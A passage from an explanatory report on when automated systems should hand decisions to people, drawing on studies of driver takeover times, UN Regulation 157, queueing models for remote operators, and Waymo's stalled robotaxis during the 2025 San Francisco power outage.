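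Stopping the discussion may be harder than the model assumes. A commander who has just been drawn into it may not notice that the agents have ended it, or may give a new order while the engines are carrying out the old one. The discussion may also leave the commander with less attention for the next decision. RIAACT plans one decision at a time, so it doesn't account for this effect.

### Testing the policy on simulated fires

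To test the RIAACT planner, Schurr and colleagues started each run at the point where the agents disputed a decision the commander had made. The fires would spread in 8.7 seconds. The planner chose between executing the decision and trying to resolve the dispute. They compared it with two fixed rules, always accepting the commander's decision and always rejecting it, and averaged the number of buildings saved over 50 runs per setting.

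The table lists the five distributions used for the time needed to settle a dispute. For each one, it shows how often the team could finish before the deadline and how well three exponential phases can match the distribution.

| Mean and deviation (seconds) | Finished within 8.7 seconds | Durations below zero | Smallest deviation possible with three phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | Nearly 100% | 0.1% | 1.7 |
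| 6 and 4 | 75% | 6.7% | 3.5 |
| 9 and 5 | 48% | 3.6% | 5.2 |
| 12 and 6 | 29% | 2.3% | 6.9 |
| 12 and 2 | 5% | Almost none | 6.9 |

The results also depended on how often the agents' objections were useful. When the designers set this probability to 0.5, RIAACT saved more buildings than either fixed rule in all five settings of the 2008 paper. The advantage shrank as disputes took longer, presumably because the team settled fewer of them in time.

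The last row is harder to explain. Only about one dispute in twenty would end before the deadline, and the 2008 planner couldn't interrupt a discussion, so it had very little room to improve the outcome. Schurr and colleagues still report a significant improvement there (p = 0.016), but they do not specify whether they compared the planner with always accepting, always rejecting or both.

The phase approximation also causes the most harm in this row. Three equal phases with a mean of 12 seconds would end within 8.7 seconds 37% of the time instead of 5%. A planner that relied on this approximation would greatly overestimate its chance of settling the dispute. The mistake would matter little if the planner could interrupt the discussion, but otherwise the planner might miss the deadline.

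The 2009 paper again found gains over both fixed rules in most settings, but RIAACT did worse in one, where the probability that an objection was useful was 0.3 and disputes took 9 seconds with a deviation of 5. When an objection is less likely to be useful, always accepting the commander's decision works better, so there is less to gain from discussion. But this doesn't fully explain the result. The planner can always choose to execute the commander's decision immediately, so if its model were correct, it should do at least as well on average as always accepting. Either 50 runs were too few to show this, or the model didn't match the simulator closely enough, possibly because its durations were inaccurate.

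A program played the commander in all these runs. This let the designers repeat each setting 50 times, but the experiments tested the planner against the same kind of assumptions that went into it. They did not measure whether a person takes three seconds, with a deviation of one second, to divide six engines between two fires, or whether people decide as well under such pressure as they do with more time. In RIAACT, the commander's decisions are equally good whether ten seconds are left or four. If decision quality falls as the deadline approaches, the agents should take control earlier than they do under the policy.

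The results therefore support the method more than the particular thresholds. A designer could use the same calculation with response times measured from real commanders, but the values of 3.9 and 3.6 seconds apply only to this example.

### Continuous time after RIAACT

Other researchers have used phase approximations for teams of robots in a more general model, where several events can be in progress at once and each has its own distribution of durations. RIAACT could use a simpler model because it handles one team decision and one action at a time.

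Schurr went back to fixed time steps for a problem with many tasks. *A Testbed for Investigating Task Allocation Strategies between Air Traffic Controllers* (Schurr, Good and colleagues, 2010) describes a simulation of ground traffic at Dallas/Fort Worth airport, with about two dozen aircraft over half an hour. A scheduler decided whether the human controller or an automated agent should handle tasks such as acknowledging an aircraft or giving it taxi instructions. In the paper's example, the scheduler planned 15 minutes ahead in 60 steps of 15 seconds, and each step was longer than the entire time available in the RIAACT experiments.

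The researchers chose fixed steps because they made the many constraints easier to write down and let the scheduler find the best plan in a reasonable time. The scheduler had to balance work quality, cost, lateness, and the disruption of moving a task from one controller to another. It also had to keep the tasks in order and stay within each controller's workload limits.

In exchange, the scheduler did not model the distribution of response times. It assigned each task a fixed duration for each controller and assumed steady progress, so a 30-second task was half finished after one 15-second step. If a task took longer than expected, the scheduler could correct the plan only when it next recalculated the schedule. Fixed durations may work for taxi instructions, which are routine and fairly predictable, but they can't represent the chance that a controller is busy with an emergency and doesn't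 respond at all.

Two experienced air traffic controllers tried the system in a total of eight runs. The study compared the scheduler with a simple scheme that assigned tasks in turn. Both controllers preferred the scheduler, and one said that his mental workload was much higher without it. However, their average workload ratings did not differ significantly. The overall rating was slightly higher with the scheduler (55 compared with 49), although most of its components were lower. With two participants, the study could hardly have detected a difference. Unlike the RIAACT experiments, it used real controllers, but it did not measure how long they took to respond when the scheduler gave them a task.

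## Automated cars that hand driving back to the driver

Researchers have measured response times far more often for drivers than for fire commanders or air traffic controllers. Most of this work concerns cars that can drive themselves for a while but need a person to take over when they reach a limit. Engineers sort such cars into levels. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. At Level 3, the driver may do something else, such as reading email, but has to take over when the car signals.

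A Level 3 car issues a takeover request when it meets something it was not designed to handle, such as missing lane markings, or when it approaches its motorway exit. As with any request, the driver has to notice it, understand the situation and decide what to do, but she also has to look up at the road and put her hands and feet back on the controls before she can steer or brake. Her deadline is the point where the car reaches its limit, and the time from the request to that deadline is called the time budget. Takeover time is the driver's response time, usually measured from the request to her first steering, braking or button press.

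### Measured takeover times

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. The studies gave 520 mean takeover times, one for each group of drivers in each condition, which averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Nearly all the studies used driving simulators, and five used a real car.

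Takeover times vary so widely because the experiments set very different tasks. In one, participants only had to brake when a red stop sign appeared, and they took 0.87 seconds on average. In another, by Politis and colleagues, the car counted down from 60 seconds, and drivers took 19.8 seconds on average. Those drivers probably could have responded much faster, but they had no reason to. An earlier review of 25 studies also found that drivers took longer when they had more time, averaging 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds with time budgets of 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds.

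Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied non-emergency takeovers. According to Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*, they observed 26 people aged 20 to 52 driving at a simulated 70 mph, with and without a distracting task. The drivers needed 1.9 to 25.7 seconds to take control. The distracting task made them slower and their times more variable.

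These drivers were also unusually well prepared. The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars* reports that the requests came every 30 to 45 seconds, so the drivers could not have forgotten that they might have to take over. A driver who has been reading email for half an hour could take longer. Stanton argued that designers should accommodate the full range of response times instead of the mean or median.

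### What makes drivers slower

Many of the studies changed one condition and kept the rest the same. The table shows how much each change altered the average takeover time in the comparisons Zhang and colleagues collected.

| Change | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 seconds |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 seconds |
| Eyes closed before the request, compared with staying alert | +1.19 seconds |
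| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 seconds |
| Reading or watching something hands-free | +0.29 seconds |
| Driver can anticipate the request | −0.54 seconds |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 seconds |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 seconds |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and the type of signal are less certain, because each comes from five or fewer studies. Age had no consistent effect, although several studies compared people in their twenties with people around 70.

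Drivers take longer to resume control when they are holding a phone than when they are reading from a fixed screen, probably because of the arm movement required. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers spent more time moving their arms back to the controls than noticing and understanding the request to take over.

Zhang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the logarithm of takeover time to estimate the combined effect of several conditions. In this model, each condition multiplies the time by a fixed factor. The average takeover time is 2.15 seconds when the takeover is urgent, the request is audible, no other traffic is involved and the driver is reading or watching something hands-free. Holding the device multiplies this by 1.26, low urgency by 1.59 and nearby traffic by 1.20. With all three, the average is about 5.2 seconds.

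Laboratory studies may underestimate how long drivers take to resume control on the road, because drivers are faster on a second attempt. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people drove in more than one condition, so many of the measured times came from people who had just practiced. A driver on the road may go weeks without a request to take over.

Lisanne Bainbridge, a cognitive psychologist, described the general problem in *Ironies of Automation* in 1983. When designers automate most of a job, the operator is left to monitor the automation, which is exhausting, and to handle the rare situations it can't. Operators no longer practice the skills they need in those situations, so they need more training than before. Zhang and colleagues similarly suggest that training drivers to take over would help more than inventing new kinds of warning, since most differences between warnings had small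 effects once the takeover request included a sound or vibration.

### How many drivers would miss a time limit

Zhang and colleagues found that a lognormal distribution fitted their 520 averages better than a normal one. This curve describes how experiments differ, so it can't give the share of drivers who respond late. If every experiment had averaged three seconds, the averages would not have varied, even if some drivers had taken ten seconds.

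To calculate that share, we need to know how much drivers' times varied within the same experiment. In the study with the 60-second countdown, the standard deviation was 9.3 seconds. If we assume that the times were lognormal, their median was about 18 seconds and their logarithms had a standard deviation of σ = 0.45. In 14 other studies that reported both a mean and a median, the means were 1.123 times the medians, which for a lognormal implies a similar σ of 0.48.

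The table uses 0.45 for the countdown study and 0.48 for both the average of all the experiments and the distracted, unhurried driver from the statistical model.

| Situation | Average takeover time | Not in control after 4 seconds | After 7 seconds | After 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all experiments | 2.7 seconds | 15% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Phone in hand, low urgency, traffic nearby | 5.2 seconds | 62% | 19% | 5% |
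| 60-second countdown | 19.8 seconds | Nearly 100% | 98% | 90% |

The assumed shape of the distribution has little effect on the last row. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would still leave 85% of drivers without control of the car after ten seconds. The shape has more effect on the small percentages, which depend on the tail of the curve.

The first row describes drivers in a typical experiment, where some drivers are slower than others. Delays also vary between experiments because some situations slow every driver. If we combine both kinds of variation, the share of drivers still not in control after ten seconds rises from 0.2% to about 1.3%.

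Even these figures are probably too low, because the studies left participants who never reacted out of the average. An agent would make the same error if it estimated response times only from the replies it received. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn against using their results to set a safe time budget. An accident might happen because one driver in 100,000 has fallen asleep, and an experiment with 20 alert volunteers is very unlikely to include such a driver.

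### After the driver takes the wheel

A driver can take the wheel quickly and still drive badly. Many studies measured takeover time up to the moment the driver had turned the wheel by two degrees or pressed the brake a tenth of the way down, so a startled driver who jerked the wheel would record a short time. Zhang and colleagues cite several studies in which drivers with little time or a high mental workload responded fast but braked or steered dangerously.

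Drivers take much longer to recover than to make their first movement. In a 2014 simulator study, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after the automation switched off. If the car had handed over because the driver was looking away from the road, the driver's gaze also remained variable for some time afterwards.

In the formulas for a transfer of control, Q(t) is the decision quality at the moment the person responds. For a driver, the relevant quality is her decision quality when the hazard arrives. Suppose her chance of handling a hazard well is 60% when she takes the wheel and rises by one percentage point per second until it reaches 95%. If the hazard comes 20 seconds after the car asks her to take over, and she takes over after five, she has 15 seconds to recover and her chance is 75%. A request ten seconds earlier would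 raise it to 85% with the same response time. A faster response to the original request could add at most five points.

Crash reports rarely separate these effects. Asia Financial's *China Grants First Permits For ‘Hands Free’ Autonomous Driving Cars* reports that three people died in China in March 2025 when a Xiaomi SU7 crashed seconds after its driver took over from an assisted-driving system. The timing is consistent with a driver who had control but had not yet recovered from the transfer, though it doesn't show that the transfer caused the crash.

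### The time limit in UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets requirements for Level 3 cars that keep their lane on motorway-type roads. The original version limited them to 60 km/h, and the version that took effect in January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h. The regulation also specifies what the car must do if the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over.

| Time since the request | What the car does |
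|---|---|
| Start | Gives a visual signal with a sound or vibration, stops any film or other activity on its own screens, and keeps driving |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Makes the warning stronger and includes a physical signal, such as vibration |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Starts a minimum risk maneuver, which slows the car to a stop with its hazard lights on |
| Standstill | Switches the system off and stays where it is until the driver acts |

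In the notation used earlier, this is H(10)A. The driver has ten seconds to decide how the journey continues, and if the driver doesn't, the car stops. The car may also slow down during that time, a coordination change that delays the traffic behind.

The fallback begins after ten seconds, but the driver can still take over until the car has stopped. From 130 km/h, stopping takes another nine seconds at 4 meters per second squared, the strongest deceleration the regulation normally permits for this maneuver. The driver therefore has at least 19 seconds in total, during which the car travels about 520 meters. From 60 km/h, the driver has about 14 seconds and 200 meters.

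These distances explain why the regulation treats foreseeable and unforeseeable events differently. A motorway exit on the car's route is foreseeable, so the car has to prompt the driver to take over early enough that it can still stop before the exit if the driver doesn't respond. At 130 km/h, the prompt has to come at least 520 meters before the exit.

The car can't wait ten seconds for the driver when it has only just detected an obstacle. At 130 km/h, its sensors have to detect obstacles at least 150 meters ahead, but it would travel 360 meters in that time. The regulation therefore makes the car responsible for avoiding the collision, with full braking if necessary. Stopping from 130 km/h takes 130 meters at a deceleration of 5 meters per second squared, so the required sensor range is just long enough on a dry road. Unlike the fire simulation, where nothing happened until someone decided,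 the car keeps the situation safe while it waits for the driver. If a serious failure may prevent it from doing so, it can start the minimum risk maneuver immediately.

Stopping can also be dangerous, because a car that can't change lanes stops in its current lane. Under the assumptions in the earlier table, a distracted but unhurried driver would miss a four-second limit 62% of the time, and the car would begin many unnecessary stops. She would miss a ten-second limit 5% of the time. If she hasn't responded after ten seconds, the chance that she takes over in the next second is about a third, so under the stopping rule it might be better to wait longer if the car could continue safely. The regulation allows this, because ten seconds is a minimum.

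The argument for waiting weakens if some drivers never respond. Suppose 2% of drivers in this situation have fallen asleep or become ill, and the others' response times follow the same distribution as before. About 7% of all drivers will not have responded after ten seconds, and roughly a quarter of those never will. After 19 seconds, more than nine in ten of those who have not responded never will. Because some drivers who have not responded at ten seconds still will and others never will, it is reasonable for the car to start braking then while leaving the driver free to take over.

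The regulation also requires the car to check for such drivers before a takeover is needed. The car must have detected at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, within the past 30 seconds. Otherwise it must warn her, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it must request a takeover. A driver who falls asleep just after showing both signs could therefore go up to 45 seconds without a takeover request. The car must also ask her to take over if she unbuckles her seat belt or leaves her seat for more than a second.

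If the driver responds by holding the wheel without steering, the car must also confirm that she is attentive before it ends the request, for instance by checking that she is looking mainly at the road ahead. She can pass this check on her gaze long before 35 seconds are up. After she takes over, the car must not automatically switch to a system that keeps steering for her. It may give some steering support that fades as she gets used to driving again, and its emergency braking must stay available.

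### Level 3 cars in 2026

The two best-known German systems disappeared from new models in 2026. BMW planned to drop Personal Pilot L3 when it updated the 7 Series in April, and Mercedes-Benz shelved Drive Pilot, according to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026). BMW's system worked only on motorways at up to 60 km/h, and the Mercedes system at up to 95 km/h, both well below the 130 km/h that the regulation allows. Personal Pilot L3 added €6,000 to the car's price and needed expensive laser sensors. heise online's *Autonomous Driving* reports that BMW also cited lack of demand.

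Both companies moved to Level 2 systems. BMW's replacement lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h, but they must keep watching the road. S&P Global Mobility (2026) reports that Ford, GM and Rivian are also extending hands-free Level 2 driving to more models.

This change requires something different of the driver. At Level 3, she can read until the car asks her to take over, and she then usually has at least ten seconds, whereas at Level 2 she has to be ready to intervene immediately, sometimes without a request. Takeover times averaged 2.1 seconds in Level 2 experiments and 2.8 seconds at higher levels, but the Level 2 situations were also more urgent and the drivers less often had something else to do. A Level 2 driver also has to watch a machine that rarely needs help, which Bainbridge considered very tiring.

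In December 2025, China's industry ministry approved two Level 3 sedans. A Changan model can drive itself at up to 50 km/h in designated parts of Chongqing, and a BAIC model at up to 80 km/h in Beijing. Asia Financial reports that the manufacturers would first run trials through their ride-hailing units. Drivers may look away briefly but may not close their eyes for long or leave their seats. If they do either, the car issues a takeover request that they must answer immediately, according to People's Daily's *China makes significant progress toward commercial application of autonomous driving*. Volkswagen has begun testing a Level 3 system in Hefei and hopes to deliver cars with it from the second half of 2027, according to UA.News' *Volkswagen receives permit in China to test Level 3 system*.

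On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). A driverless car has no driver to hand control to, so any request for help has to go to a remote operator. For cars that still need a person in reserve, the FIA argues in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that regulators should define this "fallback user" clearly and should not underestimate how demanding supervision is. The FIA represents motoring clubs, and therefore the people who would receive the requests.

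### Planning when and how to alert the driver

Regulation 157 sets the same minimum wait for every driver. The planning model of Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein lets the car adapt its warnings to its driver and choose a route that makes difficult transfers less likely.

Wray and colleagues consider a car that can drive only on some roads, such as well-mapped ones, with a driver who can handle all of them. The model records the car's location and who is in control. At each junction, the plan specifies where to go next and who should be driving. If it calls for a change of controller, the transfer may fail. The probability of reaching road s′ with controller c′ is

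P(s′, c′) = T(s, s′) × ρ(c′)

where T(s, s′) is the probability that the current controller gets the car from road s to road s′, and ρ(c′) is the probability that the attempted transfer leaves c′ in control. The current controller keeps driving during the attempt, as in Regulation 157.

Wray and colleagues get ρ from a second model, the partially observable decision process mentioned earlier, which covers the seconds before the car needs the driver. The car keeps track of the time left, the last message it sent and how likely the driver is to be paying attention, which it estimates from cameras and other imperfect sensors. At each step, the car can send a message or abandon the handover and pull over. Persistent messages are more likely to work, but they annoy the driver, so the plan has to balance effectiveness against annoyance.

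In a simple example with invented numbers, the car has time for two messages, and each can be a chime or an alarm.

| | Chime | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an attentive driver takes over | 90% | 95% |
| Chance that a distracted driver takes over | 30% | 80% |
| Penalty for annoying her | 0 | 1 |

Pulling over has a penalty of 10. If the driver is equally likely to be attentive or distracted, the best plan is a chime, followed by an alarm if she doesn't respond. Its expected penalty is 1.13, compared with 1.34 for starting with the alarm. If she doesn't respond to the chime, the probability that she is distracted rises from 50% to 88%.

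Now suppose that before the car sends any message, its camera indicates that her eyes are off the road. The camera gives this reading 80% of the time when she is distracted and 10% of the time when she is attentive, so the probability that she is distracted rises to 89%. The alarm is now the better first message, with an expected penalty of 1.54 compared with 1.88. A fixed sequence of warnings would start with the same message in both cases.

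The chance of a successful transfer affects which route the car should choose. Suppose one route takes 20 minutes but needs the driver for part of the way, and another takes 23 minutes and the car can drive all of it. If a failed transfer means pulling over and losing ten minutes, the first route takes 20.5 minutes on average when 95% of transfers succeed, and 24 minutes when 60% do. The two routes take equally long at 70%, so the car should choose the 23-minute route when the chance of success is lower than that. This lets the car avoid a transfer when it predicts that the driver is likely to be slow.

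Wray and colleagues also define when such a plan is safe. A state is "live" if whoever is in control can handle the road the car is on. A plan is "strong" if it guarantees that the car never leaves the live states. For example, the car must not enter an unmapped road unless the driver has taken over. The guarantee depends on the car always being able to abandon a transfer safely by pulling over, which may not be possible in a tunnel or in heavy traffic with no hard shoulder.

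Wray and colleagues tested their model by planning routes on real road data from ten cities, and found that the car and driver benefited from sharing the driving. But road data can't confirm the model's assumptions about people, and two of those assumptions conflict with the evidence on takeovers. The first is that the driver is always capable, so the car is in a live state as soon as she has control, even if she needs another half a minute to steer steadily. The second is that control changes only when the plan calls for it, although under Regulation 157 a driver can take over at any time.

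## One operator supervising many vehicles

A remote operator may serve dozens of vehicles, whereas a driver inside a car only has to answer that car's requests. The time one vehicle waits for the operator therefore depends on how often the others need help, and she may answer some questions minutes late even if she spends a few seconds on each.

Researchers first studied this as a question of capacity, asking how many robots one person can look after. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long a person can ignore it before its performance becomes unacceptable. The interaction time is how long she then needs to put it right. These two times determine the fan-out, which is the number of robots one person can operate at once:

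Fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a drone can fly for ten minutes before it needs help, and each problem takes the operator two minutes to fix. While one drone flies unaided, she can help five others, so the fan-out is six.

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, also used a similar equation in reverse. They measured how long robots stayed active and how many a person could run, then calculated the interaction effort from those figures. This is useful because much of the effort is thinking, which an observer can't time directly.

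An operator can reach a fan-out of six only if each drone needs help just as the operator finishes with the previous one. If two drones need help at once, one has to wait, and the formula leaves out that waiting time. In *Validating Human-Robot Interaction Schemes in Multi-Tasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues used neglect times to predict how well whole teams of robots would perform, but only under certain assumptions of independence.

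### Why a vehicle waits

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, divided a vehicle's waiting time into three parts. It waits while the operator works on its problem, while she is busy with another vehicle, and while she hasn't realized that it needs help. They called the last part a loss of situation awareness. The first part already belongs to the interaction time, so they added only the other two to the formula:

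Fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each drone in the example waits three minutes before the operator starts on its problem, the fan-out falls from six to three.

But the waiting time depends on the number of drones. The table shows this for the queue alone, assuming that problems arise at random and take a random time to fix, averaging two minutes (both with constant hazard rates), and that the operator handles them in the order they arise.

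| Drones | Average wait before she starts | Share of time she is busy | Fan-out from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8 minutes | 47% | 4.6 |
| 4 | 1.3 minutes | 60% | 4.0 |
| 5 | 2.0 minutes | 72% | 3.5 |
| 6 | 2.8 minutes | 81% | 3.1 |

The formula's result matches the actual number of drones only at four, so four is a more realistic limit than six. With four drones, the operator is also busy less than 70% of the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse above that level.

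In an experiment to measure the waits, 12 people each supervised four simulated drones on a mission against enemy air defenses. The drones followed their routes automatically, but the operator had to notice problems, such as a new threat on a route, and change the plan. Each person completed two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that required replanning and one with 13. The participants were split into four groups of three, and each group used a different display. The simplest display was a table of times, and the most automated system armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

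| Source of waiting | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Operator works on this drone's problem | 81.5 seconds | 57.6 seconds |
| Operator is busy with another drone | 35.0 seconds | 43.4 seconds |
| Operator hasn't realized the drone needs help | 263.7 seconds | 239.7 seconds |

The simulation ran several times faster than a real mission, so the proportions matter more than the number of seconds. Loss of situation awareness caused 63% of the waiting time in the lighter sessions and 72% in the heavier ones. In the heavier sessions, including the waits lowered the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the display. Cummings and Mitchell emphasize that the drop was 36% even with the most automated system.

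The study may have overestimated loss of awareness. It counted awareness as lost whenever a drone needed help and the operator was inactive, so an operator still deciding what to do before clicking on the drone would have counted as unaware. Groups of three people are also too small to compare the displays reliably.

The largest drop came with a display that highlighted busy periods ahead and recommended moving a target's scheduled time. Such a move is a coordination change, and a request for one was almost sure to succeed if made 15 minutes ahead but never succeeded just before the deadline. Operators with this display became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they overlooked drones that needed help. A coordination change can therefore use up the attention it should free, and the formula for postponing a meeting doesn't account for this.

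The operators in this experiment mostly had to discover problems themselves. A vehicle that requests help when it needs it can remove much of the delay before the operator notices a problem, but the request still has to wait in the queue.

### A queue with one operator

Suppose an operator clears two requests a minute on average whenever there is work to do. With μ as that rate and λ as the average number of requests arriving per minute, the mean response time is

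1 / (μ − λ)

and the chance that a response takes longer than t minutes is e^(−(μ−λ)t). Both include the half minute she needs on average to deal with the request itself.

| Requests per minute | Share of time she is busy | Mean response time | Response takes over 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50% | 1 minute | 14% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 2 minutes | 37% |
| 1.8 | 90% | 5 minutes | 67% |
| 1.9 | 95% | 10 minutes | 82% |
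| 2.2 | 100% | Keeps rising | Approaches 100% |

When requests increase by 80%, from 1.0 to 1.8 a minute, the mean response time becomes five times as long, although the operator works as fast as before. Response time depends on her spare capacity, μ − λ, which falls from 1.0 to 0.2 requests a minute. At 2.2 requests a minute she has no spare capacity, and the backlog grows by 0.2 requests a minute, or 12 an hour, for as long as the surge lasts.

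These results assume that requests arrive at random and independently of one another, that handling times are exponentially distributed, and that one operator answers requests in order of arrival. They also assume that the queue has no maximum length, that no request leaves before it is answered, and that the arrival and handling rates stay constant long enough for the queue to reach a steady state.

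Under these assumptions, the response time itself has a constant hazard rate, equal to the spare capacity. At 1.8 requests a minute, the hazard rate is 0.2 per minute, the same as for the Electric Elves user at her workstation. In the meeting example, asking was worthwhile if the mean response time was under ten minutes, which here means fewer than 1.9 requests a minute. Once requests reach that rate, asking the operator has no benefit, even if her judgment is excellent.

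If the system tells a vehicle how many requests are ahead, the vehicle can decide whether to ask at all, instead of learning that the queue is long by waiting for a reply. When requests arrive at 1.8 a minute, an average of nine are waiting or being handled. A request that arrives behind nine others will take five minutes on average, with a standard deviation of only about 1.6 minutes, while one that arrives when the operator is free will take half a minute.

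*A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, a NASA study by Saephan and Sadler (2025), applies the same model to one remote pilot who makes radio calls to air traffic control for a fleet of air taxis. They timed 1,075 calls from an earlier experiment with human pilots, then simulated fleets of 4 to 12 aircraft. With 4 aircraft, the pilot was busy 28% of the time and a call waited an average of 5.8 seconds before the pilot could start it. With 12, the pilot was busy 80% of the time and the average wait was 56 seconds, nearly ten times as long.

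The 56-second wait is probably too high for calls of this kind. The model assumes that the standard deviation of call length equals the mean, but the calls averaged about 14 seconds with a standard deviation of about 5. For randomly arriving calls that vary this little in length, the standard queueing formula gives a wait of about 32 seconds. Saephan and Sadler also assume that the pilot switches between aircraft instantly, but switching takes time and makes the real wait longer. With either correction, the wait still rises slowly at first and then steeply as the pilot runs out of free time.

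### Passing requests between operators

A request for a decision can move from one operator to another. *Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination* (Scerri, Sycara and Tambe, 2004) extended transfer-of-control strategies to a large number of drones and a few people. The drones' situation keeps changing while a decision is pending, and the people who could make the decision may be in different places. A small program therefore carries each decision around the group. It can request a person's input, move on to someone else, or make the decision itself.

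Suppose two operators can each clear two requests a minute, but one receives 1.8 a minute and the other receives 1. If a drone waits two minutes for the busier operator and then two minutes for the quieter one, it has a 33% chance of an answer in the first two minutes. If it tries the quieter operator first, that chance is 86%. In either order, about 9% of requests are still unanswered after four minutes, and the drone then decides for itself.

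If every drone sends its requests to the less busy operator first, though, that operator soon becomes the busier one. A shared queue, where each request goes to whichever operator is free, avoids this problem. For the same requests, the average response time across both operators is about 3.6 minutes with separate queues and about one minute with a shared queue, because neither operator is idle while a request waits for the other.

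Returning some requests to the drones that sent them also shortens the wait for the other drones. If 2.2 requests arrive a minute and a single operator can answer only two, at least 9% have to go back. The system also has to remove these requests from her queue, or she will spend time on questions the drones have already settled while other drones wait.

### Remote help for driverless vehicles

Companies that run driverless vehicles on public roads now depend on such arrangements, and in most of them the remote operator doesn't drive. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) explains that Aurora's staff give its driverless trucks information or advice, for example about an unusual road closure, and a truck acts on it only if it finds a safe way to do so. If nobody responds, the truck makes a safe maneuver such as pulling off the freeway. The truck therefore hands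 over at most a single decision and keeps control of the driving.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that the robotaxi company had about 70 human remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per agent. Agents answer a request, which typically takes seconds, and then return to a shared pool rather than watching particular cars. Each request goes only to an agent with the right certification, so the pool is less flexible than one in which any of the 70 could take any request. A team based entirely in the United States handles the most complex cases, such as collisions.

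Debate about these operators has often focused on network latency, the time a message takes to travel between the vehicle and the operator. Waymo's median one-way latency is about 150 milliseconds for its centers in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those in the Philippines, so a round trip takes about 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. The response time also includes finding a free agent, who must then look at the scene and enter an answer. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey, also from February 2026, Waymo described the average time for the whole process as "a matter of seconds" but gave no exact number.

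That average may understate how long agents take to respond. The letter explains that the cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an agent answers. If the average includes only requests for which an agent delivered advice, it leaves out many of the slowest responses, because a slow agent gives the car more time to resolve the question first. The average is also a poor guide to response times in the worst hour of the year.

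Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies about their remote operators. According to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, none of them would disclose how often operators help their vehicles, so outsiders can't calculate how busy the operators are. Typical one-way latencies ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds among the companies that gave figures. May Mobility's worst case was 500 milliseconds and Zoox's was 333. Aurora and Tesla gave neither an average nor a worst case.

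The Senate report argues that delays of this size could make an operator's advice out of date, and cites research that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. That research applies most directly to Tesla, whose operators can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour. It is less relevant to an operator who confirms that a traffic light is dark. Her picture of the scene can become outdated, but mostly because seconds or minutes pass before she answers, and the round trip to the Philippines adds only another fifth of a second.

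A quick answer can also be wrong. According to the report, the National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote operator. The companies had all said that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark at major intersections. The outage affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

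The cars could already handle a dark signal by treating it as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that they sometimes also ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they worked in smaller outages. In this outage, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in a day, and requests for confirmation spiked. The agents fell behind, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion on already overwhelmed streets.

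Waymo's account doesn't include the number of requests, the number of agents on duty or the response times. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a Waymo representative largely repeated the earlier explanation of the backlog at a January 2026 conference held by the state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission. He said that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". After a city hearing in March, The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, put the number of stoppages at almost 1,600. That would be about one for every four or five dark signals the cars crossed, although cars could also have stopped elsewhere.

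At the same hearing, a city supervisor described fire trucks and buses stuck behind the cars, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, records in its summary that Waymo apologized and said the surge had delayed both its responses to the cars and its answers on the hotline for emergency services. The hotline delay was particularly harmful because a firefighter with a car in the way needed the hotline most when the agents were already too busy to help the car move.

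Cellular network failures may also have caused some of the delay. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage knocked out cellular networks. A car without a connection can't receive an answer even if an agent is free. Waymo mentioned only the backlog in its explanation. Nobody outside the company can tell how much each cause contributed without a record of when each request left the car, reached an agent and got an answer.

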